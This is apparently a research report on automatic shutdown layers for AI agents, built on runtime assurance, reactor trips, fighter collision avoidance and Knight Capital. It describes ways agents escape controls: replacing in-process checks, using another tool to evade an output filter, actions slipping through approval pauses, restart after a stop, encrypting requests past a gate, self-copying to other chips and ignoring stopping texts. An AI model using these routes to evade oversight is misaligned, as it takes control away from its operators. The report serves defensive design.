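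For the gun to stop a missile that has passed the outer defences, four things have to go right:

P(the gun stops the missile) = P(armed) × P(working) × P(can point at it) × P(destroys it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The 1975 trial measured only the last probability. Suppose the gun destroys nine in ten of the missiles it fires at, works 75 percent of the time and can point in 83 percent of directions. An armed gun would stop about 56 percent of the missiles that reach it, and any chance that the crew has left it in standby lowers that figure further. On Stark, the first condition failed, and the second and third were in doubt.

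Nobody can fill in the formula from the service record, because the record has no reliable count of how often crews armed the gun or how many missiles came within its reach. For the same reason, nobody can estimate how many mistaken shots to expect per thousand armed hours. The death toll is also an unreliable guide. It seems to favour keeping the gun in automatic, because more people died on Stark, where the gun did not fire, than in all the accidents where it did, but a single airliner shot down by mistake could reverse that comparison.

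The service record is more useful as a list of ways to fail than as a measure of how often failures happen, because six events are far too few to estimate a rate. The events show that a crew can leave the gun unarmed, its radar can mistake a decoy for a missile, and an officer can give the order to fire too soon. The gun can also hit its target too late, or keep firing after it should have stopped.

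## How do fixed cutoffs already guard machines that cannot be fully verified?

Civilian engineers have long relied on controllers that nobody can fully verify, and have often guarded them with fixed cutoffs. These cutoffs are a closer model for shutting down an AI agent than a ship's gun is, because they restrain the owner's own working machine rather than an intruder.

The controller can even be a person. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button to get more morphine from a pump. Too much morphine can kill, and no engineer can verify the patient's behavior. The pump must still be safe whatever the patient does.

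Engineers call the general practice runtime assurance. An unverified controller runs the machine, and a simple verified monitor can take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking the monitor does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the controller changes. This helps a lot with neural networks, which developers retrain often. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself, even with a monitor.

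### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller proposes each command, and a monitor predicts the state it would lead to. If a simple, verified backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise a switch hands control to the backup.

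The monitor accepts a command only if the backup could recover from the result, however strange or sensible the command looks. Engineers can often work out whether recovery is possible. The monitor does not have to judge whether the command is a good one, which Sha notes is often impossible for a machine in the physical world.

Sha illustrates the principle with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but may not add, delete or alter any. A verified routine then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If the fast program makes a mistake or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, and a fault in the fast program can only cause a delay. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting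 it.

The Boeing 777 airliner uses the same idea. Its normal control software is new and elaborate, while its secondary software uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary software can handle.

For the design to work, according to Sha, engineers must verify three things:

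1. Faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the backup or the software that switches to it.
2. The backup runs in time.
3. The backup works correctly despite every fault that the engineers have assumed might occur.

The backup has to be simple because the effort of checking software rises steeply with its complexity. The FAA VAIL Project describes how aircraft designers therefore limit each digital safety system to one piloting function at a time. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, reports that a simple and reliable core matters more than several different designs. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, instead stresses using different designs, because identical copies of a program share its faults. The two views are largely compatible, since the 747's control laws are both simple and different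 from the 777's normal software, unlike a second copy of that software.

A designer must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. Some guards return it as soon as the machine is inside the safe region again. Others are "latched", meaning the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a human operator's review of the problem.

### When the guard has to act

A guard has to act while the backup can still succeed, which may be before anything has gone wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time, so a guard that waited for a violation would act too late.

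Engineers express this with a function h of the machine's state x, which covers things like position and speed. The safe set contains every state for which

h(x) ≥ 0

For a car heading towards a wall, with the brakes as the backup, a suitable function is

h = d − v² / 2b

where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the deceleration under full braking. The second term is the distance the car needs to stop, so h is the distance to spare.

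Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the guard takes 0.2 seconds to detect the danger and apply the brakes, the car covers another 4 metres in that time. The guard must act before the gap falls to 44 metres.

That figure depends on several assumptions:

| Situation | Gap at which the guard must act |
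|---|---|
| The example above | 44 m |
| The controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the 0.2-second delay | 46.5 m |
| The road is wet and braking falls to 4 m/s² | 54 m |
| The car is moving at 40 m/s | 168 m |

The accelerating controller is the case most specific to runtime assurance. Since nobody has verified the controller, the designer has to assume it does the worst thing possible until the backup takes over. The wet road shows a more general weakness, which is that the mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the car. A car with worse brakes than the model's can still hit the wall.

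Once the car is at the edge of the safe set, the backup has to keep it from leaving. The mathematical condition, known as Nagumo's theorem, is that wherever h = 0, its rate of change must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ 0

Full braking meets this condition. A car moving at 20 metres a second closes the gap at that rate, but braking shortens the distance it needs to stop just as fast, so h stays at zero. If the car keeps its speed, h falls by 20 metres every second.

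A guard that does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully would be safe but unpleasant. Control barrier functions give a smoother version by limiting how fast h may fall at every distance:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the wall h is large, so the controller may approach quickly, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero at the edge. With α at 0.5 per second and no delay, the guard does not start braking a car moving at 20 metres a second until it is 80 metres from the wall. If the car were still moving at that speed at 60 metres, the guard would apply half the full braking force.

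The same requirement can be put in terms of time:

detection time + action time + settling time < time to harm

Settling time is how long the machine takes to reach a safe state once the backup begins to act. For the car, detection and action take 0.2 seconds and braking takes 4. A car that kept its speed would cover 84 metres in those 4.2 seconds, so the guard must act at 84 metres under the inequality, although 44 would be enough because braking also delays the crash. The inequality is therefore too cautious where the backup reduces the danger as it works. It is about right where harm continues at full speed until the stop is complete, as when faulty software keeps sending orders until someone cuts its connection.

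### Nuclear reactors: sensors that vote

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, or "trips" (also called a scram), when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US nuclear regulator, lists ten trigger rules for one type of plant. For example, the reactor trips if its power reaches 106.5 percent of the normal maximum, or if the flow of cooling water drops to 95 percent. Most of the rules also have a milder warning level, so operators can try to correct the problem first.

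When the reactor is at low power, the power limit is stricter, at about 10 percentage points above the current level. The limit falls automatically as power drops, but only an operator can raise it, by pressing a button.

The system stops the reactor by cutting the current to the electromagnets that hold neutron-absorbing control rods out of the core. In Westinghouse plants, the current passes through two circuit breakers, and opening either one makes the rods drop and ends the chain reaction, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*. A total loss of power to the protection system also shuts down the reactor, so the design is fail-closed.

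A single faulty sensor could cause either a missed stop or a false one. Plants therefore use several sensors for each quantity and require some of them to agree. Suppose each sensor detects 90 percent of real dangers. Under a two-of-three rule, the reactor trips if all three sensors detect the danger or if exactly two do:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The three together catch 97.2 percent. Suppose also that each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks made when nothing is wrong. If the sensors fail independently, the common voting rules compare as follows:

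| Rule | Real dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 1% |
| One of two | 99% | 2% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 99.6% | 0.06% |

A system that shuts down when one of two sensors signals danger catches more dangers than one that requires two of three, but it has nearly seventy times as many false alarms. The plant in the NRC manual requires two of four, partly so that technicians can take one sensor out of service for a test and still have a two-of-three system. The two sensors must measure the same quantity, so one high pressure reading and one low flow reading do not trip the reactor.

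These figures all assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that all three miss together in 5 percent of dangers, perhaps because one technician calibrated them all wrongly, and that each still catches 90 percent overall. The two-of-three rule then catches about 94 percent of dangers, and the share it misses rises from 2.8 to 5.8 percent. Adding more sensors with the same fault could not raise the catch rate above 95 percent.

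Shared faults also dominate in real reactors, where they accounted for more than 99 percent of the estimated chance that a trip system would be unavailable in NRC (1998), a study of Babcock & Wilcox systems. Figures in another NRC document show why. It puts the chance that a certain electronic module is unavailable at 1.71 in 10,000 and assumes that about 5 percent of such failures affect all the modules at once, so the chance of a shared failure is 8.6 in a million. Two modules that failed independently would both be unavailable only about 3 times in 100 million, which makes the shared failure roughly 300 times as likely.

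The Salem plant in New Jersey had a failure of this kind twice in four days. On 22 and 25 February 1983, both of its trip breakers failed to open after receiving a valid signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to poor maintenance, which had worn out the same part in each breaker. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, the second time 25 seconds after the automatic trip had failed. Another NRC account reports that after the first event investigators looked only at why the operators had tripped the reactor by hand, so they did not discover that the breakers had failed.

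The regulator now requires plants like these to have an additional trip system independent of the main one. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the extra system has its own pressure instruments and cuts the current at a different point. Manual shutdown also helps. The 1998 study estimated that it removed 99 percent of the remaining risk of failure in one design but only 48 percent in another.

The nuclear industry accepts false stops even though they are expensive. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a trade website, counts 774 reactor trips in the United States since 2011, of which 460 were automatic. Over the last five years, reactors have taken an average of about 11 days to return to full power after a trip. The tally does not separate necessary trips from unnecessary ones. An assessment of the Calvert Cliffs plant suggests why operators accept false stops. It implies that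 the risk of a core melt would be about 11,500 times higher if the trip system never worked, although it did not account for manual shutdown.

### Fighter aircraft: a guard that waits until the last moment

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. During the third call, the aircraft rolled level and pulled up by itself, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

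Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It does not try to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or attacking a target.

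The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering, because they worried that pilots would turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so, and they would then lose its protection.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, to find out what pilots would regard as interference. The designers measured how much time was left at each recovery before a pull-up would only just clear the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by that point, so the system should interrupt only pilots who are not going to react. It therefore acts much later than a purely cautious design would, and leaves far too little time for anyone to approve the manoeuvre.

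The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when flying close to the ground or to another aircraft is normal. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low-level flight, and they can switch the system off.

Auto GCAS does not act if one of its supporting systems fails, because a sudden pull-up based on faulty data could itself cause a crash. A reactor trip system in the same situation shuts the reactor down, since dropping the control rods is nearly always safe. Fail-closed design, in which a fault triggers the shutdown, is therefore a good choice only when stopping is safe.

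The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The laboratory helped develop the system, so it is not neutral. But the system must record data on every automatic recovery, which makes individual saves easier to check than most claims about prevented accidents.

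Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service. If future flights resemble the tests, it will probably fail in fewer than about 1 in 550 pull-ups. No comparable public figure exists for Phalanx, partly because a ship cannot safely practise against many live missiles, whereas a pilot can safely repeat a pull-up many times in one flight.

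### Trading: the cutoff that was not connected

Computers at brokerage firms send orders to stock exchanges faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one such system cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight's software was ordinary code rather than a learned controller, but nobody at the firm had predicted what it would do.

According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, Knight had left a disused function in its order-routing software and then installed new code incorrectly. The new code triggered the old function, and the software no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

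Knight's systems sent automated emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, as Investment Executive reported. Knight also had a tool that monitored its financial risk. The tool was not linked to the system that sent the orders, so the orders did not stop when the firm exceeded its limits, according to Quimbee's summary of the legal case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Staff tried to find the fault while the orders continued.

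A simple rule would have stopped Knight's orders much sooner. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and had sold short another $3.15 billion, according to the regulator's order as quoted by Courthouse News. Together, these positions had grown by an average of about $2.5 million a second until the orders stopped. At that pace, a cutoff at $50 million of unwanted positions would have triggered after 20 seconds.

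Knight was already legally required to have such a control under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary, explains that brokers must have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule. The case is weak evidence about how well trading cutoffs work, because Knight's limit was not connected to one. It does show that a firm can measure the right thing and set the right limit but still lack a cutoff.

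### Guards around learned controllers

In the three systems above, the unverified part is a person, a physical process or ordinary software. Researchers have been adapting the same methods to neural networks for some years. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, they often call a guard used during training a "shield". *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a similar progression from Simplex to the Neural Simplex Architecture, which pairs a neural network with a verified backup.

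The most impressive recent test took place on a real fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a guard based on control barrier functions on a modified F-16 and flew it five times in September 2024. Their guard blends two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The weight λ is close to zero when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to one at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control.

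The test pilot was told to try to break the limits. He tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, dive below a floor of 18,700 feet and turn into forbidden airspace, sometimes several at once. The guard prevented every such violation in all 14 tests. The aircraft did exceed its g-force limits by a fraction of a g, because the guard relied on a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. It also bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between him and the guard.

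Singletary and colleagues intend the guard for AI pilots as well, and in theory its guarantee doesn't depend on where the commands come from. But a human piloted these flights, so they didn't test the guard with a learned controller. A person pushing the stick towards a known limit may also be easier to contain than a trained system that finds odd sequences of commands near the edge of the model.

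*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents blending as less disruptive than switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours switching, arguing that continuous handover is hard to verify and that barrier-function filters need more computing and can "chatter", or alternate rapidly between commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching instead. Any guard can probably oscillate at the boundary if badly tuned. The case for plain switching is stronger for a last-resort mechanism, where ease of verification matters more than smoothness.

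A guard protects only against the dangers its rule describes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fed faulty high-level commands to a simulated self-driving car. Ordinary vehicle-level safety checks were not enough to keep the car to its mission, since a car can avoid every collision and still drive into a forbidden zone. A second monitor had to check the commands against the mission. The same pattern held when a small neural network chose the commands, although that part of the experiment had only 36 runs per method.

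The guard must also be able to measure what its rule refers to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor on a physical machine can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant state to it. Altitude and speed are easy to monitor, but *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* observes that several learned controllers working together are harder, because two actions that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination.

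*GURU* brings the pattern closest to AI agents that use software tools. Its learned agents propose solutions, verified programs serve as backups, and a fixed set of rules chooses between the two. The backups include established methods for calculating orbits and avoiding other aircraft, so the system works in fields where engineers already have programs they trust.

### A known safe state

Designers of these guards start with the state the machine should end up in. They then work out which conditions the backup can reach that state from, and set the trigger rule accordingly. In the car example, the 44 metres come entirely from the requirement that the car stop before the wall.

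The safe state need not be a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car or a helicopter can come to rest, while an aeroplane's safe state may be a circle that it can fly repeatedly. For a spacecraft it may be an orbit that stays clear of other objects. Most safe states also depend on something continuing to work:

| Machine | State after the cutoff | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Car approaching a wall | Standing still | Brakes that hold |
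| Nuclear reactor | Control rods in the core | Cooling, because the fuel still gives off heat |
| F-16 | Wings level and clear of the ground | A pilot who regains control |
| Trading system | No new orders | Someone to sell the unwanted shares |

The reactor's needs are the most demanding. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) warns that losing outside electricity can make it harder for a plant to reach and maintain a safe shutdown, and that at some plants such losses account for most of the risk from internal events. The trading system has the weakest safe state of the four. Cutting off the orders would have stopped Knight's position from growing, but the shares it already held would still have risen and fallen with the market.

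Phalanx has no equivalent. The gun cannot steer a missile, slow it down or hand it to a backup controller, so it cannot put the missile in a state that is safe to leave near the ship. It can only break the missile up, and the wreckage may still hit the ship, as it did on USS Antrim. A shutdown layer has more options because it can act on the agent's own connections and credentials, but its designer must first find a state in which the agent's half-finished work does no harm.

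## What would such a layer around an AI agent consist of?

To delete a file or send an email, a language model produces text that names a tool and its inputs, and an ordinary program then carries out the action. A shutdown layer works between these two steps. It needs a gate that every action must pass, measurements with fixed limits, and a shutoff that triggers when a measurement crosses its limit.

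Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its software. The agent reads bug reports, edits the code, tests the changes and installs the new version on the computers that serve customers. This work requires wide access, so a mistake, or a hostile instruction hidden in a bug report, could do a lot of damage.

### Outside the agent, on the only path

Developers usually put safety checks inside the agent's own program, where they are easiest to add. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) object that an agent able to run code can replace a check in the same program. A running Python program, for instance, can swap one of its own components for another. A check may also cover one route to an action but miss another. Dobrin and Chmiel cite a case from the launch of Galileo Agent Control, a set of policy controls for agents, in which an agent got past a check on its output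 by using a different tool.

The software frameworks that run agents have built-in stop controls, but these don't stop every action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks, five of which let a person approve an action before it happens. Suppose the maintenance agent decides, in a single step, to delete an old database and to email customers about it, and only the deletion needs approval. All five frameworks would hold the deletion but send the email, so customers would hear about a deletion that the person might then reject. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, and all 577 actions that fell in the same step as an approval request went ahead during the pause. Cancelling was unreliable too, because a tool working in the background could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

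Real models trigger the approval fault less often than those figures suggest. On tasks that Khan wrote to make the fault possible, GPT-4o combined the two kinds of action in 14 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time.

A warning that nobody has connected to a stop is just as useless. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, separates the chance of detecting a dangerous action from the chance that detection leads to a stop:

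P(the action is stopped) = P(detected) × P(enforced, given detection)

In every framework Wang tested, the second probability was about zero by default. The framework received the warning and carried out the action anyway, so even a detector that caught 99 percent of dangers would have stopped almost nothing. When Wang made the warning binding, without improving the detector, attacks succeeded far less often, and almost never with some models. Knight Capital had the same problem because its risk limit was not connected to its orders.

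The gate should therefore be a separate program that the agent cannot get around. A firewall can block every connection from the agent's computer except the one to the gate. The gate can also hold the passwords for the company's services, so that the agent never has them. Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. It blocked every fault Khan had measured in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change the agent made. The guarantee holds only if every action must pass through the gate. A folder shared with another program may be enough to let the agent bypass it.

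### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel, which they published in June 2026, is one of the most detailed public designs for such a gate. It is a small program that must approve each consequential action. They argue that any control of this kind needs four properties:

1. **Process separation.** The control runs as a separate program, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or records.
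2. **The only path.** Every consequential action needs approval before it takes effect, and no other route exists.
3. **Fail-closed at two levels.** If the control does not answer, or its answer has an invalid signature, the action does not go ahead. If the control is missing when the agent starts up, the agent does not run, and if the control disappears later, the agent can take no more consequential actions.
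4. **Outside evidence.** Every approval leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify, signed with a key that the control does not hold.

The last property covers the case where an attacker has taken over the kernel and it now approves everything. Outsiders can detect the takeover, though not prevent it, by working out from the rules what each decision should have been and comparing that with the log.

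Requests pass four checkpoints on the way to the kernel: at the network entrance, inside the application, at each tool, and in the software that contacts the kernel. Any of them can block a request. If a developer leaves one out, an automatic check rejects the whole installation.

Dobrin and Chmiel also used software to prove part of the third property. In a simplified model of the system, they proved that if an action passes the gate, the kernel approved it and the connection to the kernel did not fail. They then checked the real code that decides whether a request may go on to the kernel. Like a circuit breaker, this code blocks all requests for a set time after repeated failures, then lets one trial request through to see whether the kernel has recovered. The decision depends on which of three states the breaker is in, whether the waiting time is over, and whether a trial is already under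 way. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the code blocks the request in every combination where it should.

The proof covers only twelve combinations, which a person could check by hand, so it is a smaller achievement than "machine-checked" may suggest. It shows that a broken connection cannot turn into an approval, but not that the kernel approves the right actions. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the rules, the signatures and the log but did not prove them correct.

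Dobrin and Chmiel ran their most realistic test on a copy of a system that the kernel already controls, a world model (a program that represents how part of the world behaves) that modifies its own components. An attacking program built to escape attempted 1,000 changes through the route the world model uses to modify itself. The kernel refused all 704 that touched protected parts, such as the kernel itself and its rules, and allowed the 296 harmless ones. The approvals matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have stopped all 704 attacks. With the kill switch on, the kernel refused 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate campaign, they sent 6,240 authorisation requests, thousands of them with forged instructions, and none got past the kernel's rules.

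These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. A fixed rule gives the same answer each time it receives the same kind of request, so 704 refusals may amount to a few distinct tests repeated many times. The number of different attacks is more informative. Dobrin and Chmiel list eight types for one stage of the campaign and acknowledge that their results do not cover other attacks. They also built the product, had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack it, and assumed that the attacker could not read the operator's signing key. The world model always responds to the same input in the same way, but a language-model agent is less predictable and might find a route that nobody listed.

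The kill switch also needs an operator to turn it on. The agent halts automatically only when the kernel is missing or unreachable. To work like Phalanx, the design would need rules that turn on the kill switch without an operator.

### Asking the agent to stop

Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, studied the opposite method, stopping an agent through the text it reads. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, first appeared in November 2025, and the results below come from a later version. The benchmark models a website owner who wants to stop someone else's agent from, for example, collecting the names and phone numbers on the site. The owner cannot access the agent but can put text on the page.

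The benchmark has 550 harmful requests, in eight categories, on seven mock websites. Each request uses a jailbreak, a way of wording it so that the model is less likely to refuse. The stopping text always appears on the second page the agent opens, so the test measures whether agents obey the text, not whether they find it. Some agents refuse the task before they get that far, and the main score leaves them out:

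stop rate = agents that stop on reading the text / agents that reach the text

If 20 of 100 agents refuse on their own and 40 of the other 80 stop at the text, the stop rate is 50 percent.

Lee and colleagues tried four stopping texts. One was a hidden command, and another was a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws. A third was a string of characters that a program had optimised to make a model refuse. The last, AutoGuard, was a text that a learning algorithm had picked from 100 candidates because it worked on many models. They also gave harmless tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2, to see whether the texts would stop those too:

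| Stopping text | Harmful agents that stopped (average) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Hidden command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

None of the texts was both effective and selective. The averages also hide large differences between agents. AutoGuard stopped 98 percent of the image-reading agents running on Grok-4.3, but only 16 percent of agents instructed to ignore such texts. The legal notice stopped almost none of the agents running on a model without its safety training (0.16 percent). The notice seems to work only on models that have learned to respect the law, and such models are also less likely to take on a harmful task. This kind of stop therefore tends to fail when alignment training fails, even though that training is one of the outer defences it is supposed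 to back up.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared asking agents to halt with using a fixed interceptor to halt them on the same task. When a halt order appeared in a tool's output, agents running on six models stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23 percent). Munirathinam then added an interceptor to the program that runs the model. It scanned each tool result for the halt order and ended the run before the model could respond. It stopped all 120 trials with a halt order and none of the 60 without one. Munirathinam points out that this perfect score follows from the design, so the trials mainly confirmed that the code worked. The interceptor has no effect on an agent that runs outside the program, and anyone who can insert the order into a tool's output can also halt the agent.

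The wording of a KILLBENCH text is fixed, but a model's response to it depends on the model's training and instructions, and may change whenever the developer retrains the model. With an interceptor, an engineer can read the rule and predict the result for any model. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in none of 20. TechTarget's guide to kill switches for businesses therefore exaggerates when it warns that an agent with the option to ignore a kill command will do so, but an owner cannot tell in advance how a new model will behave.

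A stopping text is still useful where an interceptor is impossible. A website owner can't put an interceptor around an intruding agent because the agent, like a missile fired at a warship, belongs to someone else. A company that runs its own agent controls the program around it, so it can block the agent's actions without asking it to stop.

### What the layer measures

Around an agent, the following quantities are about as easy to measure as position and speed are for Phalanx:

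| Quantity | Where the layer reads it | What an unusual value can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to computers not on an approved list | The gate or firewall | Data is leaving, or unknown code is coming in |
| Use of credentials that nobody issued to the agent | The gate, or the service that checks the credential | The agent has found or stolen a password |
| Spending and number of requests | The gate's own counters | The agent is stuck in a loop or doing far more than its task requires |
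| Number of running copies | The system that starts programs | The agent is multiplying |
| Changes to the guard | A fingerprint of the guard's files | Someone or something has tampered with it |
| Time since the last approval signal | A clock in the gate | Contact has failed, or a person has withdrawn approval |

A fingerprint is a number that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. Dobrin and Chmiel's system regularly compares the running kernel's fingerprint with one the operator has signed.

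None of these quantities describes what the agent is trying to do. The gate should keep its own count of spending, because the agent could edit its own log and a supplier's bill may arrive hours late. The gate must also be able to read the requests. If the agent encrypts a message before it reaches the gate, the gate can read the message's destination but not the credential or command inside.

Rules about individual actions have drawbacks even when they work. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a rule-based shield that checks an agent's tool calls. In one experiment, the shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per run with planted hostile instructions and 4.6 per harmless run. In a larger experiment, enforcement typically added two tool calls and another round of planning. In 79 runs, every route to the goal broke a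 rule, so the task failed.

### What each stopping action reaches

Once a measurement crosses its limit, the layer can act in several ways. Each leaves something running:

| Action | What it stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | New actions | Actions already in progress, and programs the agent has started |
| Revoke credentials | Use of any service that checks them, including by copies of the agent | Work on the agent's own computer, and open sessions that a service does not recheck |
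| Cut the network | All traffic to and from the agent's computer | Work on that computer, and anything the agent has started elsewhere |
| Stop the computation | The agent's program, and any copies the layer can find | Jobs on other computers, and orders waiting at other services |
| Cut the power | Everything on the machine, including other people's work | Copies and jobs on other machines |

Revoking a credential may stop more of an agent's activity than cutting the power, although cutting the power looks the most drastic. Suppose the maintenance agent has scheduled a job on a rented server to delete old files every night. Switching off the agent's own computer would leave that job in place, but revoking the credential would stop the deletions if the job needs it to reach the files.

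It is usually safer for the layer to revoke the agent's credentials first, then cut the network, and stop the program last. Many companies run software that automatically restarts a program when it stops, so an agent stopped before its credentials are revoked may be running again a few seconds later with all its access. A pause is the mildest action because it preserves the agent's memory and lets the work resume after a false alarm, so it suits the measurements most likely to give false alarms.

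Commercial products offer most of these actions. TechTarget describes hard stops, which end the agent's connections and programs and revoke its keys, and quarantines, which suspend a single task. "Circuit breakers" are the commercial feature most like Phalanx because they act without a person when spending or request rates pass a limit. Other products, such as ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, monitor agents and revoke permissions when they detect a policy breach. MuleSoft's kill switch, according to Axios, can also halt just a single request or session. MuleSoft makes the strong claim that its order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

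A kill switch that works over a network can fail along with the network. TechTarget recommends that the agent go into a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with the kill switch. The gate should enforce that mode, for the reasons Dobrin and Chmiel give. An agent that can run code might be able to unlock itself.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers want to build the shutdown mechanism into the chips that run AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords, each unlocking a set amount of computation. Once a chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence.

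Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as some of its additions. A block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, its allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
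3. The authority signs a licence for that number. Since the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The chip stops when its permission runs out because, as Petrie explains, an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden and disconnected from the internet.

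The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work. But a chip with a three-day licence can keep running for up to three days after the authority decides not to renew it. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would stop a chip far sooner, but it would also cause more false stops.

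No such licence was in general use in 2025 or 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that current chips might be able to enforce licences after an update to their built-in software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms by feasibility and places hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences at the research stage. NVIDIA, the leading chipmaker, opposes the idea and wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors."

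American legislation has concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, to prevent smuggling to China. In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group had called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

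A licence does not respond to the agent's behaviour, so it could serve only as a slow backup. The layer would block the next renewal after one of its own rules tripped. This would not stop an agent that had copied itself to another company's chips, because the copy would run on that company's licence.

### A sample rule set

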